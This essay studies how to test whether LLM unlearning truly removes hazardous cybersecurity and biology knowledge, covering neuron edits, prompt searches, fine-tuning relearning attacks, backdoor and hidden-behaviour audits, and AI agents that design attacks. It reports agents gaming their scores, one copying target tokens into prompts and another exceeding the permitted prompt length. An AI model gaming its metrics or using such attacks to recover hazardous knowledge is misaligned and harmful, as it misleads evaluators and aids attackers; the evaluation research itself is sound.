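Better evidence against the objection comes from how models store facts. In a companion post, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons. For 15 of the 18 facts they tested, the number was 44 to 273. Restoring a few dozen neurons is therefore unlikely to have supplied many separate facts. More plausibly, it removed the interference.

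A different edit worked on two other unlearning methods, K-FADE and CUT. Training with these methods had shifted the model's internal state in one overall direction whenever it read a cybersecurity question. After Shone and Dunlap removed that direction, the model ranked the right answer first on 72% to 84% of questions, up from 32% to 47%.

The tailored edit revealed knowledge that full-text scoring alone would have missed. Under full-text scoring, the right answer ranked first on only 32% to 47% of the questions before the edit, which would have suggested that much of the knowledge was gone. The nine models outside the group of 14 should not be counted as successes until someone has examined each one as closely.

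### Does inspection need tailoring too?

Inspection can be easier to standardise than an attack. Shone and Dunlap used an AI agent or a simple similarity search to select neurons, based on the passages that activate them most, automatically written descriptions, and a tool that links a neuron's output to the words it makes more likely. None of this required training a new detector for each model. *Watch the Weights* (2025) goes further by analysing a fine-tuned model's weights directly, without samples of the text involved, and applies the same approach to unlearned models and to models with planted backdoors.

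A separate experiment by Shone and Dunlap suggests how well a standard set of inspection tools can work across different models. They asked Claude Opus 5.5, an AI model made by Anthropic, to find hidden behaviours that fine-tuning had added to 58 models. 凤凰网 reports that Claude's accuracy was 40% when it could only read the models' answers, 61% when it could also push each model along the directions that fine-tuning had changed most, and 75% when it had readings from individual neurons as well.

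Nobody had to design a new tool for each of these models, which is encouraging. But the auditor was looking for something that training had added, and removed knowledge may leave less to find. Even so, the auditor missed a quarter of the cases, and the same AI model graded its answers using notes on what each model had been trained to do. An auditor checking a new unlearning method would have no such notes on whether the knowledge was gone.

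The two mechanisms also require different kinds of inspection. Reading the middle layers should reveal the answer if the model calculates it and suppresses it late, but not if noise disrupts the calculation earlier. That would explain why RMU looked safer than NPO under the logit lens in the tests by Łucki and colleagues. Choosing the wrong internal feature can mislead evaluators in the same way. In the LessWrong study *probing knowledge recovery in unlearned models*, an edit aimed at refusal recovered nothing.

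Testers who inspect the model therefore do some of the tailoring when they diagnose it rather than when they attack it. This can still save a great deal of effort, because a tester who knows where the interference enters knows what to change. But a future method may disrupt answers in a third way, perhaps spread so thinly over the network that no small group of neurons stands out. An inspector who found nothing in that model, like an attacker whose prompts had failed, would not know whether the knowledge was gone or still hidden.

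### Recognising an answer and being able to use it

Knowledge that shows up under inspection may be of little use to an attacker. A model can favour the right answer among four options but be unable to state it without them. Infobae notes that Shone and Dunlap did not test whether any of the 14 models could help someone carry out a cyberattack. Their result contradicts a claim that the knowledge is gone, but not a claim that the model is now less helpful to attackers.

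What remains in the weights after unlearning matters more when anyone can train them. *bitter lessons from distillation robustifies unlearning*, a post about the experiments in which Lee and colleagues unlearned Korean and arithmetic, explains that a little training may quickly restore a lost ability if the structure that supported it is still in the weights. The training only has to reconnect that structure to the model's output, which is easier than building the ability from nothing.

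A method that removed knowledge instead of hiding it might look worse on current tests, because different subjects share neurons. Shone and Dunlap found a neuron in a Llama model that makes the word "John" more likely in two unrelated settings: when the answer is John the Ripper, a program that cracks passwords, and when it is the John credited with one of the Gospels. Deleting everything that supports a cybersecurity fact could damage unrelated knowledge, whereas a trigger that adds noise only to cybersecurity text leaves the general exam score almost unchanged. Benchmarks that reward a low score on hazardous knowledge and a high score on general knowledge may therefore favour methods that hide knowledge.

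Shone and Dunlap suspect that it may be impossible to remove all cybersecurity knowledge from a trained model, including facts outside the forget set, and suggest separating such material during the original training. As Inc. Russia points out, their results apply to the models and methods they studied and don't prove that complete removal is impossible. A count of surviving answers also doesn't measure how much protection is left. To find out how quickly an attacker could make the remaining knowledge usable, someone still has to fine-tune the model and compare it with one that never had the knowledge.

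## What does a tailored search cost, and can it be automated?

Rando and colleagues call the search for adaptive attacks impractical but do not quantify the effort it takes. Tuning a known attack mostly takes computing time, because it means trying many learning rates, schedules and training sets. Inventing an attack for a new unlearning method takes expert time. Łucki and colleagues, for example, had to trace RMU's distortion to particular words before they knew what to change. Programs have long been able to do the tuning, and since 2025 researchers have also tested whether AI agents (language models that write and run code on their own) can invent attacks.

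### The price of tuning

Suppose a tester lists every combination of settings worth trying and draws $N$ of them at random. By the same arithmetic as for repeated seeds, the chance that at least one draw lands in the best fraction $q$ of the list is

$$1-(1-q)^N.$$

| Random draws | Chance of reaching the top 5% | Chance of reaching the top 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 64% | 18% |
| 40 | 87% | 33% |
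| 60 | 95% | 45% |
| 300 | almost 100% | 95% |

The formula doesn't depend on the number of settings, so an attack with ten settings needs no more draws to reach its top 5% of combinations than an attack with three. Reaching the top 1% as reliably takes five times as many draws, and even the top 1% may not be good enough. If only one combination in a thousand defeats a method, nine-tenths of the top 1% will still fail to defeat it. The search also can't try a setting that nobody put on the list.

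*Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (Kuo, Smith and Yadav, 2026) reports an experiment on models trained to refuse. Trying 20 random configurations, about a fifth of the full search, achieved on average 60% of the full search's success rate. Trying ten configurations that had worked well on separate questions achieved 85% of it, so some knowledge of what tends to work helped more than making twice as many tries at random.

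The number of runs grows quickly when a study compares several methods. Testing five unlearning methods on two base models, with three families of attack and 40 settings for each family, takes 1,200 runs, or 6,000 with five random seeds. A fair control also needs the same search on a version of each base model that never learned the material, which adds another 1,200 runs. At an hour per run, the 7,200 runs would take one processor 300 days, or eight processors more than five weeks. At an assumed price of $2 an hour, they would cost $14,400, a trivial amount for a large AI company but potentially a serious expense for a small university group.

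A tester can avoid most of the repeat runs by repeating only the best setting for each combination of method, model and attack. But a setting that works half the time may fail on its single trial and drop out of the search. The full grid of models, attacks and settings that Hossain and colleagues set out to search would take about 7,560 runs. Membership tests on individual records can take much more computation, because they need hundreds of trained comparison models.

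Longer runs also take more compute. Like earlier research on image classifiers, Zloczower and colleagues recommend plotting an attack's success against its length and checking that doubling the length no longer helps. Few real attackers could run 100 steps but not 1,000. When testing whether knowledge was removed, the tester has to double the control run too, since longer training also teaches the model more.

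### Programs that search for prompts

Automatic attacks on unlearned models date back at least to August 2024, when Yuan, Jin and colleagues (2024) introduced the Dynamic Unlearning Attack framework in *Towards Robust Knowledge Unlearning*. It uses the same kind of gradient search as GCG to find text that makes the forgotten answer more likely when added to a question. They tried it on ten Llama models, each trained with NPO to forget a different subject.

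Yuan and colleagues report recovering the knowledge in 55.2% of questions. But the added text improved on the same questions without it by at most about 15 points, so the models probably revealed much of the knowledge without an attack. The attack became weaker when the search could not use the test questions, and weaker still when it could not use the subject itself.

More surprisingly, Yuan and colleagues found that text optimised on the original model worked almost as well as text optimised on the unlearned one. This might help test methods like RMU, which leave the search with no useful gradient, although they tested this only on NPO. The framework automates the choice of words, but people still chose the objective and the search method, which stay the same for every unlearning method.

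*REBEL* (Rybak, Batorski and colleagues, 2026) replaces the gradients with a language model that writes prompts. The program scores the unlearned model's responses, keeps the most promising prompts and has the language model rewrite them. It can try up to 4,220 prompts per question over five rounds. For the 400 questions in TOFU's largest forgetting task, that is up to about 1.7 million prompts for each unlearned model, though the search for a question ends as soon as one prompt succeeds. The table shows the share of questions for which the search recovered the answer.

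| Unlearning method | TOFU, plain question | TOFU, after search | WMDP biology, plain question | WMDP biology, after search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NPO | 4.8% | 36.3% | 25% | 60% |
| SimNPO | 2.0% | 60.0% | 22% | 33% |
| Gradient difference | 0% | 8.3% | 21% | 31% |
| Training to answer "I don't know" | 0.5% | 22.0% | 32% | 93% |

SimNPO did worst of these four on TOFU and nearly best on WMDP. The TOFU models had one billion weights and the WMDP models had eight billion, so the table doesn't show which method is safer. It does show that a search can turn a nearly perfect score into a poor one without anyone studying the method first.

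It is harder to say how much of this is recovered knowledge. The model that writes the prompts receives the hidden answer and can include parts of it in a prompt. On WMDP it also receives the likelihood of each of the four options, and only has to make the right one the most likely. Rybak and colleagues compare their search with plain questions and with sampling up to 1,000 answers per prompt. Neither comparison shows what the search would extract from a model that never had the knowledge. The low scores for gradient difference are just as ambiguous, because real removal, a damaged model or a badly fitted search could each produce them.

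### Agents that design the attack

Inventing an attack requires working out why existing ones fail. Carlini and colleagues' benchmark, *AutoAdvExBench*, tests whether a language model can do this for image classifiers. Its creators include Rando and Tramèr, who had called adaptive evaluation impractical a month before the benchmark's March 2025 version appeared. An agent receives a defence's code, and optionally the paper describing it, and must alter images so that the classifier's accuracy falls to less than half. The benchmark has 51 defences in their original research code and 24 that teachers had rewritten as clean exercises.

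The agent that did best on the original code used Claude 3.7 Sonnet and broke 11 of the 51 defences. An agent using the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet broke 18 of the 24 exercises. Attempts cost between $0.51 and $3.74 per defence, depending on the model.

Carlini and colleagues divided the work into four steps, which shows where the best agent failed. It got 31 of the 51 defences running in a usable form and made 22 of them differentiable, so that an attack could follow gradients. A simple one-step attack then worked on 13, and a full attack on 11. So 29 of the 40 failures came before any attack began, often because of awkward code. No model broke any of the 16 defences written for an obsolete version of a software library.

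The later failures matter more for unlearning. When a defence's gradients did not help the attack, the agent never found the right fix. Giving agents a published paper describing a successful attack on the defence did not help much either. These agents could carry out a standard attack but could not diagnose why it had failed, and the attack that defeated RMU depended on such a diagnosis.

Carlini and colleagues reported better results in a version published later in 2025. Claude Opus 4 alone broke 30% of the original defences, and the strongest combination of agents broke 37% of them and 87% of the exercises. All these scores come from 2024 and 2025 models and probably understate what current agents can do.

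*Claudini* (2026) had agents try to improve the attack algorithms themselves. An agent started with more than 30 published prompt attacks, their scores and a fixed computing budget. It then repeatedly wrote a new algorithm, tested it and read the results. The practice task was to make a model output ten random tokens. For comparison, a conventional tuning program had 100 trials on each of the 25 best published attacks, or 2,500 in all. The agent, built on Claude Opus 4.6, beat the best of those results by its sixth experiment, and its best algorithm eventually reached a loss about ten times lower.

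The gains carried over to a real defence, on a model the agent had never worked on. The model has 70 billion weights and was trained to ignore instructions planted in the text it reads. The agent's best algorithm succeeded against it every time, while the best conventionally tuned attack succeeded 82% of the time. The comparison of six experiments with 2,500 trials also suggests that tuning and inventing are less distinct than they look. The agent made most of its progress by combining parts of existing attacks and adjusting their settings, with few new ideas.

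Other studies automate this work for jailbreaks and for attacks on AI agents. In *AutoRISE*, Gautam and Bahramali (2026) let a coding agent rewrite a whole attack program, including its overall strategy, and gained 17 points over the strongest earlier method on models not used to develop the attack. *APEX* (2026) uses GPT-5.4 to tailor three existing attacks to each defence it compares, with feedback from the defended system.

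No published study appears to have used a coding agent to design attacks on unlearning methods. Shone and Dunlap came closest when they used an AI agent to help select neurons in unlearned models, but they decided themselves what to do with those neurons. Some of the obstacles in *AutoAdvExBench* would be smaller here. Researchers often release unlearned models as ordinary weights that standard software can load, so an agent would seldom have to revive old code. But the agent would have fewer examples to build on, because the literature on attacking unlearned models is much smaller than the one on jailbreaks. In *Claudini*, the best loss for Claude Opus 4.6 was 0.12 when it started with the full library of attacks and 2.12 when it started with only one.

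Cheating is probably the bigger problem. Within eight attempts, an agent built on GPT-5.5 was copying the required tokens into the prompt and having the model repeat them. This gave the lowest loss of any agent's method, even on new targets, because the algorithm receives each new target before it starts. Against the real defence, the same shortcut did worse than ordinary tuning. In another run, Claude exceeded the permitted prompt length and searched through random seeds once it had run out of real improvements.

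An agent told to maximise the share of removed knowledge it recovers from an unlearned model could take an equally easy shortcut by training the model on the missing answers or putting them in the prompt. Testing on new questions would not prevent this if the attack also received their answers. The agent would have to be scored on facts whose answers it never gets, as in Deeb and Roger's test, or on how much more its attack recovers from the unlearned model than from one that never knew the material.

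### Does fine-tuning need much effort at all?

An elaborate tailored search may be unnecessary when the attacker can fine-tune. A comment under *The case for unlearning that removes information from LLM*, the forum post where Roger presented his work with Deeb, argues that fine-tuning favours the attacker far more than jailbreaking does. Playing the attacker properly is tedious with jailbreaks, but with fine-tuning "even playing the attacker a little gets you massive returns", because a defender finds it much harder to patch individual attacks. The comment appears to be Roger's, since he answers a question about what it meant in *All of Julian Stastny's Comments + Replies*, a page collecting one reader's exchanges.

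If Roger is right, a failed fine-tuning attack is much better evidence than a failed prompt attack. Let $s$ be the chance that an attack brings the knowledge back if the model still has it, and suppose that the attack never succeeds if the knowledge is gone. A tester who starts out undecided and sees the attack fail should then put the chance that the knowledge is still there at

$$\frac{1-s}{2-s}.$$

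If an attack nearly always recovers hidden knowledge ($s = 0.95$), the probability that such knowledge remains after the attack fails is about 5%. With $s = 0.3$, it is 41%, hardly lower than before the test. The disagreement with Rando and colleagues is therefore largely about how high $s$ is for an attack that took little effort.

It looks high for ordinary unlearning methods. *Beyond Forgetting* (2026) studied methods that, like RMU, redirect a model's activations. Training on a few examples from the forgotten topic, or close to it, fully restored the knowledge, whereas the prompt attack that Łucki and colleagues had adapted was likely to receive uninformative gradients. Training on examples from one hazardous subject also restored knowledge of the other. That knowledge was probably still in the model, since biology examples are unlikely to have taught it cybersecurity.

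*Layered Unlearning for Adversarial Relearning* (2025) proposes that current methods add an inhibitor, a mechanism that blocks the knowledge in certain contexts, and that many facts share it. Fine-tuning on a few of those facts would then remove the inhibitor and release the rest, which fits the recovery across subjects. A small effort could fail if a method used several separate inhibitors, because training on some of the facts might remove only one. Even with a single inhibitor, the choice of examples matters, since in *Beyond Forgetting* training on unrelated text did not restore the knowledge.

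Methods built to resist fine-tuning are a harder test of Roger's view. TAR survived many of its developers' attacks, so $s$ was low for some reasonable first attempts. But it failed against LoRA and a gentler learning-rate schedule. Roger expects that TAR's developers could train it to withstand LoRA as well, but he finds it "not reassuring" that the protection did not extend to LoRA without that training. He advises testers to run at least the basic variations that broke TAR and RepNoise.

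Later results mostly support him. Harmfulness rose in every defended model that Zloczower and colleagues trained further, though only slightly in a few cases. Kuo and colleagues edited the weights of safeguarded models directly instead of fine-tuning them. This raised the rate of harmful answers on one benchmark from 2% to 73% for a defence called SEAM, but only from 5% to 26% for a version of TAR. Both studies measured refusal, so they are better evidence of the attacker's advantage than of what unlearned models still contain.

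Roger also sees a danger in effective defences against fine-tuning. A developer could make a model "forget" hazardous facts except when a prompt contains a secret password. If the model also resisted fine-tuning, Deeb and Roger's test would miss the facts even though they were still in the weights. His confidence in the test depends on such defences continuing to fail. A method that combines unlearning with resistance to fine-tuning therefore needs the most thorough attacks, because either part could make a low-effort attack fail.

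### When "impractical" is the right word

When the weights are public and the unlearning method is an ordinary one, a few fine-tuning runs are often enough to refute a claim that knowledge was removed. Even Arditi and Chughtai's investigation of RMU took only days.

Comparing many methods, with a separate diagnosis, tuned attack and matching control for each, takes thousands of runs and a lot of expert time. One research group can rarely provide both. Agents may reduce the expert time needed, but we won't know by how much until someone tries them on unlearning methods. For now, testing methods that resist fine-tuning takes similar effort, since each of their known failures came from changing something specific about the attack.

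Outside testers who can reach a model only through an interface have to rely on prompts. If a search finds nothing, they cannot tell whether the defence worked or the search was too weak. More computing helps, as Rybak and colleagues found, but testers still cannot tell when to stop searching.

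## What can a report of successful unlearning credibly claim?

The people who invent an unlearning method can test it much better than outsiders who can only send prompts, because they have the weights and training code and understand the method best. Eight papers from 2026 give examples of how developers use that advantage. They came from searches for papers that report robustness tests, so they probably test more carefully than most.

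In *Preemptive LLM Unlearning Against Forbidden Capability Acquisition via Gradient Sealing*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) try to make a model hard to teach a forbidden subject. They train a copy of the model on the subject, find the units that become more active, and push those units in the real model into a range where their gradients are close to zero. In *RepSelect*, Sondej, Yang and Mahdi (2026) keep unlearning away from the directions in the weights that an attacker's fine-tuning changes most. In *Representation-Aware Unlearning via Activation Signatures*, Mahmood, Bhuiyan and colleagues (2026) suppress the internal pattern linked to a named person. In *UnlearningSoup*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) average the weights of several models to avoid repeated tuning. *BLADE* proposes a new training method, while *Not All Change Is Damage* (2026) and *Model Immunization Beyond Condition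 Numbers* (2026) propose additions to existing ones. *Beyond Forgetting* studies the side effects of methods that work like RMU.

| Paper | Attacks | Tuning and budget | Repeats and comparisons | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li, Wang and colleagues | Fine-tuning | On TOFU, one learning rate per base model, set without a defence; ten passes. On WMDP, 150 steps | One seed; undefended model | "stronger resistance" than earlier methods |
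| Sondej and colleagues | Fine-tuning, examples in the prompt, one adaptive attack | 30 trials to tune each unlearning method; ten passes of fine-tuning | Scoring on facts the attacker did not train on | "robust forgetting is achievable" |
| *Beyond Forgetting* | Logit lens, adapted prompt, pruning, activation editing, fine-tuning | Search over pruning settings; 5 to 1,000 fine-tuning examples | Original model | "not robust to knowledge recovery" |
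| Yang and colleagues | Other languages, jailbreaks, relearning | Seven runs to tune each unlearning method | Conventionally tuned models | Robustness "comparable" to tuned models |
| Mahmood and colleagues | Indirect and disguised prompts | Nine kinds of prompt | Up to three seeds for the new method, one run for each rival | "operational evidence", not a "formal guarantee" |
| *BLADE* | Relearning on the forget set | One pass, one learning rate | One seed | The new method and one rival "suffer" |
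| *Not All Change Is Damage* | Fine-tuning of all weights, on harmful or harmless data | Two forgotten TOFU authors | Four methods, with and without the addition | "remains effective against full-parameter attacks" |
| *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* | Relearning on the forget set | Up to 60 examples | NPO without the addition | "effectively prevents the knowledge recovery" |

### How the choices tilt the results

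On TOFU, Li, Wang and colleagues chose the attack's learning rate once for each base model, using the undefended version, and applied it to every method. This keeps the comparison consistent and stops developers from using a weaker attack on their own model. But it favours defences in general, since a rate that suits an undefended model may not suit a defended one. It favours gradient sealing in particular, because sealing is meant to shrink the gradients the attacker follows.

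A toy network in the gradient-sealing paper shows why. Let $\delta$, a number between 0 and 1, measure how active the forbidden pathway still is after the defence. One training step of size $\eta$ then raises the forbidden output by

$$\Delta S_{\text{undefended}} = \eta, \qquad \Delta S_{\text{defended}} = \eta\,\delta^2.$$

The attacker can cancel the factor $\delta^2$, which Li, Wang and colleagues present as the benefit of the defence, by choosing a larger learning rate. A step of size $\eta/\delta^2$ raises the output by exactly $\eta$, as if there were no defence. Real models are less simple, because large steps can damage them and common optimisers already partly correct for small gradients. Only a search for the best learning rate on the sealed model could show how much protection is left. The paper's definition of success lets the attacker choose the optimiser and the schedule, but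 its experiments hold both fixed.

On Qwen3.5-2B, the attack was a poor test of the defence because it taught even the undefended model almost nothing. In this part of the study, the base models had never seen the 20 forbidden authors, and the attack tried to teach the models about them. The researchers measured extraction strength, the share of an answer, counted back from its end, that the model predicts correctly. Ten passes of training raised it from 6.0% to 6.9% on the undefended model and from 3.4% to 5.4% on the sealed one, which finished lower but gained more. Li, Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the sealed model started lower and that the gap narrowed.

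On the larger Qwen3.5-9B, gradient sealing did not stop the attack. When the defender and the attacker used different facts about the same authors, the undefended model reached 90.9% after five passes and the sealed one 92.9%. Sealing still ranked first among the defended models, so this result counts towards the paper's total of first or second place in 34 of 36 comparisons. On Llama-3.1-8B, the highest score among attacked versions that kept at least 90% of their general ability was 86.2% with sealing and 53.7% without. Sealing may have kept the model usable for longer while it learned, which would help the attacker.

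The WMDP results suggest testing any attack on a method that others have already broken. After 125 steps of fine-tuning, all nine defended models scored between 34% and 40% on biology, including an RMU model at 34.8%. Yet Łucki and colleagues had brought RMU to 62.4% with five training examples, and *Beyond Forgetting* reports 59.0% for a very similar model, also with five. The comparison is rough because the models, data and kinds of fine-tuning differ. Still, an attack that fails to break RMU can't show that gradient sealing is safe.

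*Beyond Forgetting* also shows how much apparent robustness depends on which attacks a paper includes. One of its models was unlearned with a variant of RMU that replaces the random direction with one linked to truthful answers. Unlearning lowered this model's biology score from 63.9% to 29.7%. The logit lens then gave 28.0%, the adapted prompt 33.1% and five-example fine-tuning 25.3%. A paper with only those three attacks could have reported excellent robustness. But pruning reached 56.1%, and activation editing reached 62.8%, recovering 97% of the lost score. Fine-tuning had also cut the general exam score from 54.9% to 47.4%, so its low biology score probably reflects damage to the model rather than resistance to the attack.

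Developers often spend more effort tuning the defence than the attack. Yang and colleagues trained each existing method seven times on TOFU and chose among the resulting models by how well they forgot and retained before any attack. That may select fragile models. Sondej and colleagues found that longer unlearning improved the score before an attack but weakened resistance to it. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* attacked every model with the same budget and found that the methods that looked best beforehand regained the most afterwards, with RMU on Zephyr regaining 28 percentage points. In one of *BLADE*'s comparisons, the two methods with the best scores before relearning, BLADE and PDU, were the two whose scores worsened after it. Yang and colleagues' finding that their averaged models are about as robust as tuned ones is therefore weak evidence of how robust either kind is.

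Sondej and colleagues ran the most demanding self-test of the eight. They avoided TOFU's recently planted facts, trained the attacker on facts that the test did not cover, and reported the attacker's best checkpoint over ten passes. They also tuned every unlearning method, including their own, to resist the fine-tuning attack. This is better than tuning for the score before an attack, but it fits each method to the attack it will later face. Their adaptive attack, which exploits knowledge of how RepSelect works, reused existing settings. It did no better than ordinary fine-tuning, which could mean that the defence held or that the attack needed its own settings.

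Their headline figure also needs careful reading. After relearning, RepSelect's reduction in the probability of the forgotten answers was 4 to 40 times as large as the best rival's. All methods had to stop once they had changed the model's behaviour on ordinary text by a small fixed amount, and within that limit the rivals barely unlearned the hazardous biology. The ratio can be large even when both reductions are small. If an answer's probability starts at 50% and ends at 49% with one method and 40% with another, the second reduction is ten times as large, but the answer still has four-fifths of its original probability.

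Weak comparisons also make a new method look better than it is. Mahmood and colleagues tested whether prompts that often left out a forgotten person's name could still recover facts about that person. Their method cut recovery from 63.9% to 20.2%. Three of the four rival methods leaked more than the untouched model, one at 74.6%, which suggests that those methods were a poor fit for the task or that the measure is noisy. Mahmood and colleagues point out that nobody had tuned the rivals to resist such prompts. They also ran each rival only once, which is risky because results can vary widely between runs. On a small DeepSeek model, their own method revealed the person's name at an average rate of 45.6% over three seeds, with a standard deviation of 33.6 points.

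A small attack budget also favours the defence. In *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers*, relearning with 60 examples brought an NPO model's biology accuracy to 63%, but only to 36% with the new addition. The difference is real, but it doesn't show that the addition prevents recovery, because 36% is already well above guessing and an attacker could use more examples. *Not All Change Is Damage* reports less recovery with its addition for all four methods tested. This is evidence of improvement, but it doesn't show how much knowledge an attacker could still recover.

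Some evaluation choices can instead make unlearning look less successful than it was. *BLADE* and *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* both train the attacked model on the forget set, so some of the apparent recovery may be new learning. The sizes of these errors are unknown, so there is no reason to expect this one to cancel out the effect of a short attack or a badly chosen learning rate.

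### Why developers stop too early

Developers know their method well enough to find its weak point, but they have little to gain from finding it. They improve the method when an attack succeeds and can publish once an attack fails, so testing tends to end at the first attack the method survives, even if that attack is weak.

Luck adds to this when developers choose among many versions of a method using the same test they later report. Suppose 30 versions are equally robust, and random error moves each one's score by about two points. The best-scoring version will look about four points better than it is. Testing the chosen version with new questions and a new attack would correct this.

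None of this requires dishonesty. Tramèr and colleagues weakened thirteen image defences, and nearly all the developers had run adaptive attacks of their own. Some of the 2026 papers also openly disclose their limitations. *BLADE* reports that its method does badly under relearning. An appendix to the gradient-sealing paper states that its follow-up analyses used settings chosen based on the attack's own results, without equal tuning for the rivals. Readers who stop at the abstract will miss these disclosures.

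*Beyond Forgetting* gives the frankest report on robustness. Its team had little to lose by being frank, because the paper is about side effects of unlearning, such as making a model more truthful, and its argument doesn't depend on the knowledge being gone. Its first author, Dang, also led the 2024 paper that treated the prompt attack's uninformative gradients as an explanation of RMU's robustness. The new paper finds the same weakness in the prompt attack, adds four other attacks, and concludes that the knowledge may only be masked.

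### Would the proposed remedies work?

Qi and colleagues want developers to claim robustness only against a stated threat model. A developer using gradient sealing might then claim only that it slows fine-tuning at a learning rate chosen for an undefended model. That claim could be accurate but useless, because an attacker can easily change the rate. A threat model should therefore justify each limit it places on the attacker. A limit of sixty training examples would be sensible for a company that runs its own fine-tuning service and can refuse larger uploads, but not for weights that anyone can download. With that condition added, the requirement works well, and it would have narrowed several of the conclusions in the table.

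Rando and colleagues favour smaller, formal problems. Li, Wang and colleagues include one. They prove that a single small training step can raise the forbidden score by at most

$$\eta\, L\, \lVert \Pi g \rVert + O(\eta^2),$$

where $g$ is the attacker's gradient, $\Pi g$ is the part of it that affects the forbidden subject, and $L$ limits how quickly the score can change. The proof assumes that the forbidden subject depends, to a first approximation, on separate directions in the weights. It identifies what a defence should reduce. But the TOFU attack takes 130 steps, and the bound grows with $\eta$, which the attacker controls. The theorem therefore can't support a claim about the whole attack.

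Deeb and Roger's test is a more useful formal problem because a tester can strengthen the attack without teaching the model the answers. However, it works better for separate facts than for broad skills. Sondej and colleagues apply the same idea by splitting facts into training and test sets.

Yoon and colleagues would reserve the term "machine unlearning" for matching a model retrained without a given forget set. Researchers who used the term would then have to name their reference model, explain where it came from, measure the distance to it, and test for general skills that the model gained from the deleted data. None of the work on WMDP's hazardous topics would qualify. Gradient sealing on TOFU would fail for a different reason: the model never trained on the forbidden authors, so removing them from its training data changes nothing, and perfect unlearning would mean leaving the model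 unchanged.

One objection is that a company may only want its system not to answer. Yoon and colleagues accept this as a worthwhile goal but think it should have another name. Another objection is that a retrained model may still answer from data the company is entitled to keep. They consider this correct behaviour for unlearning, and think a company that still wants the model not to answer is asking for something else. They would also accept qualified terms, such as "data unlearning" and "behaviour unlearning", if each had its own standard of evidence.

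Using the qualified terms is more realistic, since researchers already use "unlearning" for both goals. Either change would make it clearer which claim a successful attack refutes, but it would not improve the attacks themselves. A developer could rename a method "suppression" and still test it with one short fine-tuning run.

Independent re-attack deals with the incentive directly, because outsiders gain from breaking a method. It has already changed what is reported about RMU, RepNoise and TAR. The survey *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* uses figures from Łucki and colleagues to describe RMU's robustness. But an outsider who wants a striking result may use an attack that teaches the model the answers, making unlearning look less effective than it is. Re-attacks therefore need the same controls as the developers' own tests.

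Outsiders can properly test a claim of unlearning only if developers publish the exact unlearned weights they tested. If outsiders rebuild the model from a description and get a different result, the difference may come from the rebuilt model. The same doubt applies to the conflicting results for the adapted prompt on two RMU versions of Zephyr. Developers should also release the original model, the attack code with its seeds, and a retrained reference model if they have one. When the original weights are already public, publishing an unlearned copy gives an attacker almost nothing new. A company with a closed model would have to give selected testers private access instead.

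### Rewriting a claim

Suppose the developers of a hypothetical method, FadeOut, write that it "permanently removes hazardous biology knowledge and is robust to relearning attacks." Their evidence is that the model's score on 1,000 biology questions fell from 65% to 29%, and that one fine-tuning run with standard settings raised it only to 31%.

A reviewer asks for better tests. The developers run three kinds of attack, then repeat each one, searching just as thoroughly, on a comparable model that never learned the material.

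| Attack | Budget | FadeOut, worst result | Model that never knew |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 29% | 28% |
| Prompt search | 20,000 prompts | 33% | 31% |
| Activation editing designed for FadeOut | Ten designs | 32% | 30% |
| Fine-tuning on biology facts outside the test | 40 settings, up to 3,000 steps, best setting repeated with five seeds | 41% | 38% |

The worst result is a recovered share of 33%, which sounds bad for FadeOut until one looks at the last column. The other model reached 38% without having had anything to recover. With 1,000 questions, the three-point difference between the two models has a margin of error of about four points either way, even before allowing for variation between training runs. The developers could now write:

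> FadeOut lowered an eight-billion-weight model's score on 1,000 biology questions from 65% to 29%, and its score on a general exam from 60% to 58%. We attacked the unlearned model with 20,000 searched prompts, ten activation edits designed for FadeOut, and fine-tuning for up to 3,000 steps on biology facts outside the test. We tuned the fine-tuning attack on the unlearned model itself, over 40 settings, and repeated the best one with five seeds. The most successful attack run raised the biology score to 41%, recovering 33% of the lost accuracy. A comparable model that never learned the material reached 38% after an equally thorough search. We found no clear evidence that the knowledge remained, but we could have missed a difference of about seven points, a fifth of the drop from unlearning. We did not test longer training, other models or written answers.

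The revised claim omits "permanently" because no finite set of attacks could support it, and "removes" because the knowledge might still be there in a form that these attacks can't reach. It gives numbers instead of "robust" so that readers can decide whether 3,000 steps is enough for the attacker they have in mind.

The new version also holds up better if someone later breaks the method. Suppose an outsider finds an attack that brings FadeOut to 55% while the other model stays at 38%. The original claim would then be false. Every measurement in the new version would still be correct, and readers would know that the developers' attacks had missed knowledge still in the model.
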